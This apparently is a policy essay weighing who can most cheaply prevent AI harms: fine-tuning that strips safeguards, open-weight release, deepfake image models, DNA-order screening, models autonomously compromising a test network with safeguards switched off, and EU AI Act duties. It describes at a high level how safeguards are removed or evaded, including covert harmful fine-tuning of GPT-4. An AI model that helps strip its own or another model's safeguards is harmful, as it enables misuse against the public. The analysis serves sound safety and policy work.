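A clinic could test the model itself, but that would take a lot of time. Suppose a developer reports that its note-taking model makes a serious error in 1 percent of notes. A clinic would need to check about 1,000 notes to have a good chance of noticing if its own rate is 2 percent. At five minutes each, that is roughly 80 hours of a doctor's time, and a thousand clinics doing the same would spend about 80,000 hours.

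Developers can also learn about uses after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can examine what customers send and what the model returns, where its contracts and privacy law allow. Suppose a failure affects one note in 20,000. A clinic that produces 5,000 notes a year will see it about once every four years and will probably think it was a fluke. A developer serving a thousand such clinics will have about 250 examples a year.

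A developer monitoring all its customers is much worse at finding a failure that is common at only one of them. If the error rate is 0.5 percent at 999 of the clinics and 5 percent at the last one, the overall rate is 0.505 percent. The developer could compare clinics one by one, but it would first have to know which notes were wrong. A note that lists a medicine the patient has stopped taking looks like any other to the developer, while the clinic can ask the patient. When a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer does not receive the notes at all.

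## Do a developer's safeguards survive changes made by others?

The argument for acting on developers was that one fix in a model reaches every product built on it, but this holds only while the fix stays in the model. A company that fine-tunes the model can remove the fix, deliberately or by accident, and everything built on that company's version will then lack the fix too. Laufer and colleagues excluded this possibility from their game by assuming that a specialist can only add safety.

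### Adding capability and weakening safeguards

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe how a downstream developer can raise risk by making the model more capable or by weakening the original developer's safeguards. Either can happen without bad intent. A security firm might train a model to find flaws in its clients' software, and an attacker who obtained that version could use it to break in. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts and never notice that it now refuses fewer dangerous requests, because the firm tests the model only on contracts.

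A model's capabilities can be improved at low cost after training. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which estimated how much extra computing power in training would produce the same gain as a later improvement. For most of the improvements studied, the answer was more than five times the original amount, and for many it was more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Suppose a developer estimates that its model would need three times as much training to become useful for some dangerous task. A customer could close that gap with one inexpensive modification, so the developer has to test the model with likely improvements added or leave a much wider margin.

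Removing safeguards can also be inexpensive. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews the early experiments, on models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Fine-tuning on harmful data removed much of these models' safety training at little cost, and fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data also made them give more harmful answers on average. Those models are old, but *GradShield* (2026) describes the same weakness in open-weight models and in models that customers fine-tune through a developer's service. It adds that seemingly minor choices in testing can change the measured level of safety, so a company that runs a single test after fine-tuning may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

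The altered model may pass to companies that had no part in altering it. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), organisations take fine-tuned models from public websites without repeating the original safety training, often with incomplete information about how the models were made. They must decide whether to use such a model, block it or repair it, and the paper proposes a repair that needs no further training. A downstream company that knows a safeguard is missing can therefore restore it if it wants to.

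### Safeguards that last longer

Much safety training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, which is why further training can undo the safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They removed text on dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons, from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. More than 90 percent of the documents passed a keyword filter. In the strictest version they discarded all the rest, and in another they had a small AI model review some of them. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training.

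The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text related to biological threats, totaling 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

But a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second kind of safeguard helped prevent this, though none of their defences withstood a combination of attacks. They also measured knowledge with test questions as a proxy for weapons work, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones. Filtering also has a drawback for legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher may need some of the biology it removes.

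Developers have started to use such methods. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models as an attacker might and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. The report also notes that people can still disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples, and that nobody can yet reliably test how well safeguards will hold up against real attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to monitoring after release, and finds little research on safety tools made for open-weight models.

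How much durability is worth depends on where the misuse happens. Suppose misuse of a model would cause $10 million of damage. For $2 million, the developer can add a safeguard that prevents 90 percent of the damage wherever it remains in place. If a share s of the misuse moves to altered copies, the safeguard prevents

9 × (1 − s)

million dollars of damage. When s is 10 percent, that is 8.1 million. When s is 80 percent, it is 1.8 million, which is less than the safeguard cost. Altered copies can be rare and still account for most of the misuse, because people who intend harm look for them. Now suppose that a more durable safeguard costs 3 million and prevents only 60 percent of the damage, but does so in every copy. It is the better purchase once more than about 44 percent of the misuse moves to altered copies.

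### Keeping the weights or publishing them

A developer that offers its model only through its own service can inspect the data customers use for fine-tuning, restrict what they change, monitor how they use the resulting model and close their accounts. Customers can sometimes hide harmful fine-tuning from the developer. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service so that it followed harmful instructions. But once the developer learns of such a weakness, it can fix it for every customer.

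Publishing the weights ends that control. The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024), based on a workshop held with the software platform GitHub, points out that the original developer can no longer shut down systems that others build with the weights. Some control passes to the websites that host models. A website that also runs a model for its users can monitor that use much as the developer could, but it cannot monitor what people do with copies they download.

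Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model and repair its flaws, and fewer decisions rest with a handful of companies. Any rule that discourages publishing weights gives up some of these benefits. Keeping a model closed may also help only for a limited time, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

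Nobody can recall published weights, so a delay can be worthwhile even when publishing has a positive expected value. Suppose open weights would bring $10 million a year in benefits for five years, with a 10 percent chance of misuse costing $200 million. Publishing now is worth 50 − 20, or $30 million. If the developer first spent a year offering the model through its own service, and that year revealed whether the misuse would occur, it could publish only in the safe case. With four years of benefits left, the expected value would be 0.9 × 40, or $36 million. The Partnership on AI lists this kind of staged release among its 15 measures. In practice, a trial year would reveal less, because customers of a closed service cannot do everything with the model that they could do with a downloaded copy.

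Control over a model also helps only if the developer uses it. In late December 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI developed and ran itself, began posting thousands of sexualised images of adults and children on the social network X at users' request. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers on 9 January, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same image generator through Grok's website and app. A safeguard in the model would have covered all these routes.

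### Intimate images made without consent

The same kind of abuse occurs with open-weight models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 versions of image models that people had fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. Nearly all were on the website Civitai, and together they had been downloaded close to 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 studied more closely, 96 percent depicted women, some of whom had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many descriptions hinted at sexual use. Making one of these versions required only a few photographs and an ordinary home computer.

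Several parties could prevent some of the harm, but publishing the weights changes what each can achieve:

| Party | What it can do | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Remove abusive and sexual images from datasets | Helps only with models that developers have yet to train |
| Model developer | Filter training data, test how easily others can alter the model, decide whether to publish it | Can improve the next model but not the copies already downloaded |
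| Hosting site | Reject or delete harmful versions, ban people who upload them, ask for proof of consent | Still works on that site, though copies can move elsewhere |
| App maker | Block requests to undress real people, take reports from victims | Still works, if the app maker wants to prevent the abuse |
| Distributing platform | Remove images and limit their spread | Still works, but only after someone has made the image |

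The choice of training data can greatly limit what a model does. Ding and colleagues mention DeepNude, a 2019 app that could not undress men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. But they also cite research in which image models could produce sexual images of children even with filtered training data. A model may be able to combine things it learned separately, and a user can add a missing face by fine-tuning. Filtering may therefore do less to prevent such images than to prevent biological weapons, where the missing knowledge is much harder to replace.

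Developers could still do more before release. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, finds that users mostly rely on two open model families for this abuse, Stable Diffusion and Wan, and that neither has effective protections. It also finds that a harmful version of a model is hard to remove from the internet even after the original host deletes it.

Civitai's spring 2025 ban on all models of real people suggests that hosts can still reduce the supply. Ding and colleagues cite a report by the news site 404 Media that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to another host, Hugging Face. That is only about 15 percent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. Others may have moved to private groups, and the copied ones may have been the most popular, but the ban seems to have made most of these models harder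 to find.

The uploads also came from few people. About half of the 2,804 accounts in the study by Hawkins and colleagues had uploaded only one model each, so the other 1,400 or so had uploaded 96 percent of the total. Banning those accounts would have removed most of the supply, at least until their owners opened new ones. Civitai did enforce its rule against models for making photorealistic images of children. Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site, and it reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse material.

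Companies that never handle the model may be able to take some of the most effective steps. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a company withdrew an essential service. Ding and colleagues also cite an audit of 85 websites that offer to undress people in photographs. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. App stores can also remove apps that offer this. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with more than 705 million downloads, and both companies removed dozens after press coverage.

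The social network acts last, after the victim has suffered some of the harm, and it often acts badly. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites research in which victims found platforms' reporting processes opaque, hostile and ineffective.

An EU ban on AI systems that make these images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material. The ban also covers use, according to the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A regulator can inspect an app much more easily than it can discover what someone does with a downloaded model at home.

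### Three options for lawmakers

Williams and colleagues compare three responses to risky modification: regulate downstream developers, require upstream developers to limit the risk, or pass no new rules and rely on guidance and existing tort law.

Regulating downstream developers would let officials act against whoever removed a safeguard and help well-meaning companies know what to check. But there are a great many downstream developers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules, and many could not recognise a risk that came from a model they did not train.

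A lawmaker could exempt most of them by setting a threshold, but the criteria that are easiest to measure predict risk poorly. A threshold based on cost or computing power would cover a bank's large, harmless project and exclude almost every deepfake model in the study by Hawkins and colleagues.

Under the upstream option, a developer would have to consider how others might modify its model, test the likely modifications, vet customers who want to fine-tune it and tell them which changes are unsafe. Many developers already do some of this, and a regulator would have few companies to supervise. However, the regulator might have no power over a customer who removed the safeguards anyway. A developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the developer to do. Most of these duties are impractical for models with public weights, which leaves testing, filtering and deciding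 whether to publish the weights.

Williams and colleagues also worry that developers would forbid too many modifications. Suppose a modification is worth 50 to a hospital, causes an expected harm of 10 to others and earns the developer a fee of 5. A developer that has to pay for the harm will forbid the modification, although it would do far more good than harm. The hospital could agree by contract to cover the 10, as in Coase's bargain, and Williams and colleagues note that contracts can shift liability this way. But people who download open weights usually do not negotiate with the developer.

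Guidance and tort law avoid most of these drawbacks. Courts can deal with risks that no legislator foresaw, and they impose liability only when harm has occurred. But a victim would have to prove that a particular developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Ding and colleagues found that the websites that make intimate images do not disclose which model they use, so victims of these images may be unable even to identify the developer. Guidance helps companies that want to be careful, but it does not stop people from removing safeguards on purpose.

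Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and covering modification risks in any rules for upstream developers. They expect such rules to be necessary because voluntary measures and slow-moving tort law may leave too much risk. They argue that upstream developers have the resources to reduce this risk, and that regulating them avoids having to regulate thousands more firms. They would add duties only for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and only if modified models continue to cause harm despite the other measures.

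Under the proposed test, if the original model was already regulated, the duties would apply to anyone who knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards, or who had other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. That person would have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that new precautions dealt with it.

This would suit a company that makes a powerful model better at chemistry, but it fits intimate images less well. If the law regulated only the most capable models, it would not cover people who modified a small image generator. If it did cover the generator, few of those who use it for abuse would register. Williams and colleagues called verifiable examples of harm from modified models surprisingly scarce. The count by Hawkins and colleagues fills part of that gap, though it measures available models and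 not the images people made with them. Williams and colleagues leave hosting sites for later research, but for this harm a duty on hosts looks more useful than one on either kind of developer.

### Testing before and after a change

Aviation regulators in the United States and the EU have long required a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft to obtain a Supplemental Type Certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a firm that adds winglets (upturned wing tips) to save fuel. The firm must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with the winglets attached, not just that the winglets are sound. Minor changes face lighter requirements, while a fundamental redesign may need a completely new certificate.

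A similar rule would require anyone who modifies an AI model to test the whole model again, with more testing for larger changes. Deciding which changes are large is difficult. Aircraft regulators can ask whether a part affects weight or structural strength, but even minimal fine-tuning can change an AI model's behaviour in unexpected ways, as Hacker and Holweg (2025) point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They would therefore combine a measure of computing power with a structured review of what could go wrong to decide how much testing a modifier must do and when EU law should treat it as a model provider.

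Their wider proposal is "federated compliance", in which the developer and the modifier share the testing. The developer tests the original model under general conditions. The modifier repeats those tests on its own version, compares the results and adds tests for the intended use. Small firms could do a simpler review using templates, but they would remain liable for harm. Developers could deposit original models in a voluntary reference collection, so others could later check where a fault came from.

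Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model into a chatbot that decides who can buy car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates. If the original model discriminates in the same way, Hacker and Holweg would hold its developer ultimately responsible. If only the insurer's version does, the insurer would be responsible. If both contributed to the harm, a victim could recover the whole loss from either.

A fair comparison of the original and modified models needs enough tests. If the original gives a discriminatory answer in 10 of 1,000 tests and the modified model does so in 30, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the counts are 1 and 3 in 100 tests, chance could easily explain the difference. A small firm that can afford only 100 tests might pay for a fault it did not cause, or miss one that it did cause.

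The party that caused a fault may also not be the one that could have prevented it most cheaply. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse questions about making a toxin but leave the knowledge in the model. A chemistry company might then fine-tune the model for its own work and accidentally weaken the refusals. The original model would pass the test and the modified one would fail, so comparing them would identify the chemistry company as the cause. But if filtering the training data would have cost the developer 20, and restoring the refusals would cost 50 such companies 2 each, or 100 in total, the developer was the least-cost avoider.

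## For deliberate misuse, is it cheaper to restrict the model or protect the target?

The party that can prevent a deliberate misuse most cheaply may be outside the AI value chain. A company that keeps its servers up to date is harder to break into, whichever model the attacker uses. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous piece of DNA stops the customer whether they learned the sequence from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

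Curl and Rozenshtein describe this choice with a metaphor from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Lawmakers can defang the wolves, by limiting what attackers can do, or armor the sheep, by protecting their targets. They recommend the second approach where possible, because restrictions encourage workarounds, often require concentrated power to enforce, and can make AI less useful to everyone else.

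### When protecting the target is cheaper

For some harms, the target cannot be protected. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of nuclear weapons, which governments can only keep scarce or deter others from using. Similarly, a woman whose photographs are online cannot stop a stranger from fabricating a sexual image of her.

The cost of a defence depends on how many targets need it. A developer restricts its model once, while ten thousand hospitals and water companies may each have to buy their own protection. But some defenders can protect many targets at once. An email provider that filters out fraudulent messages protects all its customers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue, partly for this reason, that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model.

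The speed of the harm matters too. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an attack on critical infrastructure, or a viral deepfake in the last days of an election, leaves little time to respond. This is a problem for defences that start after the attack, such as a vaccine that takes months to make, but not for repairs made beforehand.

Unlike a repair to a server, a restriction on a model also loses its effect once anyone can download a similar model. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made this objection in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), arguing that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls so quickly that keeping the ability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls.

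*Protecting Society From AI Misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) defends restricting some AI capabilities, even though a restriction can block more legitimate use than misuse. It considers a restriction justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and there is a targeted way to restrict the capability. It also supports restricting some things other than AI that an attacker needs. The disagreement with Toner is therefore mostly about how often other measures are insufficient, which differs between biology and computer security.

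### Biology: screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as instructions, and most laboratories order DNA from companies that synthesise it. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. It usually knows more than a model developer because it has the customer's name, institution and delivery address, and the sequence itself rather than a question about it. If a vaccine laboratory's order is flagged, the laboratory can explain its work and still receive the DNA, so screening hinders legitimate researchers less than a model that refuses everyone.

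The weakness of screening gene synthesis orders is that some companies don't do it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily and have estimated that they hold about 80 percent of world capacity. They may stop a smaller share of attackers than that, because someone who expects to fail the check can look for a company that doesn't screen. This is what Varian calls a weakest-link case, in which protection depends on the supplier that does the least.

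Suppliers that do screen orders can also miss dangerous ones. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them filled the orders.

Governments have left much of the screening of DNA orders to the suppliers. The White House's 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The British government published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025. A rule that closed the gap would have to cover a fairly small number of suppliers, plus the makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories print their own DNA. It would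 also have to apply in enough countries that an attacker could not order from abroad instead.

AI can also weaken screening. The software looks for similarity to known sequences, and a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a single update that improved the checks at many suppliers. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

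How much model safeguards add depends on how complete the screening is. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone attempts an attack that would cost $1 trillion. Model safeguards fail to stop 44 percent of attackers, the figure from the earlier example of 20 attempts, and screening by every supplier would miss 10 percent. If the two fail independently, the expected losses are:

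| Precautions | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Neither | $1 billion |
| Model safeguards only | $440 million |
| Screening by every supplier only | $100 million |
| Both | $44 million |

With complete screening, the model safeguards save a further $56 million a year. If the attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen, screening saves nothing and the safeguards save $560 million a year, ten times as much.

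These figures overstate the danger because they assume that anyone who got past both checks would succeed, even though the laboratory work is difficult. Screening can't stop someone who takes a pathogen from nature or uses a poison that requires no synthetic DNA, though model safeguards might. Curl and Rozenshtein also mention better ventilation and faster vaccine development, which would protect people from natural epidemics too. But ventilation has to reach far more places than a screening rule does, and a vaccine arrives after the first people have fallen ill.

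Screening is more like a restriction than a protection for the target, because it keeps material away from attackers but doesn't make people harder to infect. It is the kind of non-AI restriction that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, and it suggests that lawmakers looking for the least-cost avoider should consider every step an attacker has to take.

### Computer security: a simulated network for $168

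In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Eight months later, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a much better defended network without human help.

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing this network, called Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It worked with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weak path for models to find.

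| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might have refused. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with people on duty might have noticed the intruder within 15 hours. Still, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer.

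The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. However, the best-defended systems may still have been out of reach for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested it against real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of the challenges Irregular classed as Hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none classed as Elite.

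A low price matters because it changes which targets are worth attacking. Let a be the cost of an attempt, p the chance that it succeeds and g the attacker's gain. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, an attack pays when

pg > a.

Suppose a successful attack on a small company would bring in $40,000, and a team of human hackers would charge $20,000 for an attempt. The company can deter them by keeping their chance of success below 50 percent. If an attempt using a model costs $168, the company has to keep the chance below 0.42 percent. A real attacker has expenses beyond the model, such as laundering the money, but many companies that were once too small to be worth attacking may now be worth it.

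The same condition can make restriction and protection complements. Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of success, better security would cut it to 40 percent, and a successful attack would cost the company $100,000. If attacks are cheap, he tries either way, and better security lowers the company's expected loss from $60,000 to $40,000. If a restriction on models brings the price of an attempt back to $20,000, better security lowers his expected gain from $24,000 to $16,000, so he gives up and the company's expected loss falls to zero. The restriction alone would not deter him, because his expected gain of $24,000 would still exceed the price of an attempt.

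For many attacks, though, restricting the leading models would make little difference, because the attackers don't need them. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software used with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Similarly, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations last summer, most got in through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

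Against attacks like these, the target is probably the least-cost avoider. Changing a leaked password takes minutes and works against every attacker who has the old one. In *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. The case for restricting models is stronger for their newer ability to find a way into networks whose owners have already taken basic security measures.

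### The cost of defence falls too

The abilities that make attacks cheaper can also make software safer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Unlike an ordinary test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Claude also found and fixed bugs in the process.

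Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic cites the kernel, or core, of the seL4 operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. However, the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, while Claude's proofs concern crashes and memory errors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of the computer. A library could pass and still send a customer's file to the wrong person. Proofs about libraries also don't protect a company whose administrator has lost a password.

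Even so, cheaper proofs could change who the least-cost avoider is. Suppose 2,000 companies use a library whose flaws would let attackers do $5 million of damage, and that any of three precautions would prevent all of it:

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost before AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library's maintainers | Prove the code free of these flaws | $4 million | $100,000 |
| Companies using it | Isolate the library from their other systems | $2 million | $2 million |
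| Model developer | Refuse requests to look for such flaws | No such model | $1.5 million |

Before AI, the companies should have acted. With AI, the developer could prevent the damage more cheaply than the companies, though the cost would fall mainly on security researchers whose requests its model refuses. But the maintainers could now prevent the damage for a fifteenth of the developer's cost. One repair to the library reaches everyone who uses it, as a fix to a model does.

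In this example, restricting the model could prevent the cheaper solution, because a maintainer needs a model that will look for flaws. A developer can partly avoid this by checking who its users are. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use Anthropic's models for legitimate security work, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*.

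### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

AI lowers some of the costs of defence much more than others. Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 potential flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*). If checking and repairing each flaw took two hours, the whole list would take about 25 person-years, and the high and critical flaws alone would take about seven.

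Maintainers, many of them volunteers, do that work. Help Net Security reports that they have become a major bottleneck, even though Anthropic sends them detailed reports. They may be able to make the repairs at the lowest cost, but they receive almost none of the benefit, and the thousands of companies that use a library for free are unlikely to organise to pay for its repair. Coase expected bargains like this to fail. A government or a model developer could pay instead, and Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers deal with the reports.

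Large software makers are moving faster. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But a patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, so both the maker and the user have to act. Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was, which makes it more dangerous to delay installing it.

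Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will benefit more from AI for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. He quotes security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. If an attacker's agent crashes a machine, the attacker can try another, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network may lose access to patients' records. The hospital therefore needs approvals, tests and a way to reverse the change, and better models will not remove all of those steps.

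### Restricting a model while defenders prepare

If defences take longer to prepare than attacks, a temporary restriction can be useful even to people who doubt that a permanent one would work. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She would use that time to prepare defences rather than try to stop the capability from spreading.

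The buffer in computer security may be short. In its 2025 evaluations, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured narrower gaps. At a lag of 6 to 10 months, people could first download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between May and September 2027. The institute warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger advances of 2026, and chip controls may delay them. Stolen weights or illegally resold access could also end the buffer early.

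Suppose a new capability would cause $10 million of damage a month for three years. A developer can restrict it for eight months, until an open-weight model catches up. This prevents 90 percent of the damage during that time and blocks legitimate work worth $1 million a month. Alternatively, 10,000 organisations can spend $4,000 each on better security, which takes six months to install and then prevents 70 percent of the damage. Over the three years, the net benefits are:

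| Policy | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Restrict the model only | $64 million |
| Protect the targets only | $170 million |
| Start both at once | $221 million |
| Restrict, and begin protecting the targets after eight months | $178 million |

Doing both is best because the restriction protects the organisations during the six months while they are still installing their defences. But if the restriction makes them feel safe enough to delay installing those defences until the open-weight model appears, the restriction adds only $8 million to what they could have achieved without it.

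The result also depends on the number of targets. If more than 52,500 organisations each had to spend $4,000, protecting them would cost more than it saved, and restricting the model would be the only worthwhile option of the two. That threshold would be much higher if a few software makers could do most of the work of protecting them. If a single successful attack could kill thousands of people in the first month, the restriction could be worth far more than the table shows, because later security improvements would not undo the harm.

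In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will largely determine its effects. In the example, that pace is the six months the organisations need. If they needed 12 months, starting both policies at once would still bring a net benefit of $192 million, but the capability would be freely available for four months while the targets were still unprotected. A developer could not close that gap by improving its own safeguards, because by then the attackers would be using someone else's model.

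## How do today's laws divide the duties?

Laws written for AI mostly divide duties among the companies that make, adapt and use it, and leave the duties of the targets of misuse to other legislation, such as cybersecurity rules. The most detailed AI law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and is being phased in until August 2028.

The EU AI Act has two sets of rules. One covers general-purpose models and gets stricter as models become more capable. The other covers AI systems and depends on what people use them for. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software company turns it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire staff. The developer falls under the rules for models. The rules for systems apply to the software company as the "provider" of a high-risk system and to the supermarket chain as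 its "deployer".

### What model developers must do

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Nearly all of these duties concern information, so a developer whose model often produces false information can comply with Article 53 by describing the problem accurately.

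Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

The Act does not specify how much risk reduction is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter commits to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and go ahead only if the model passes. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also accepts deadlines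 for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. Only a harmonised standard (a technical standard the EU has officially recognised) can do that, and the Commission has not yet asked for one on general-purpose models.

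### What sellers and users of high-risk systems must do

The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and parts of policing. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

The provider of the system has most of the duties. In the hiring example, the software company must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, check its data for bias, keep records, write instructions, and show that the tool is accurate and secure. It must also design the tool so that a person can oversee it and, before selling it, assess whether it meets the requirements.

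The supermarket has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor how the tool performs, keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it uses the tool. Oversight therefore depends on both the provider, which must make it possible, and the supermarket, which must staff it.

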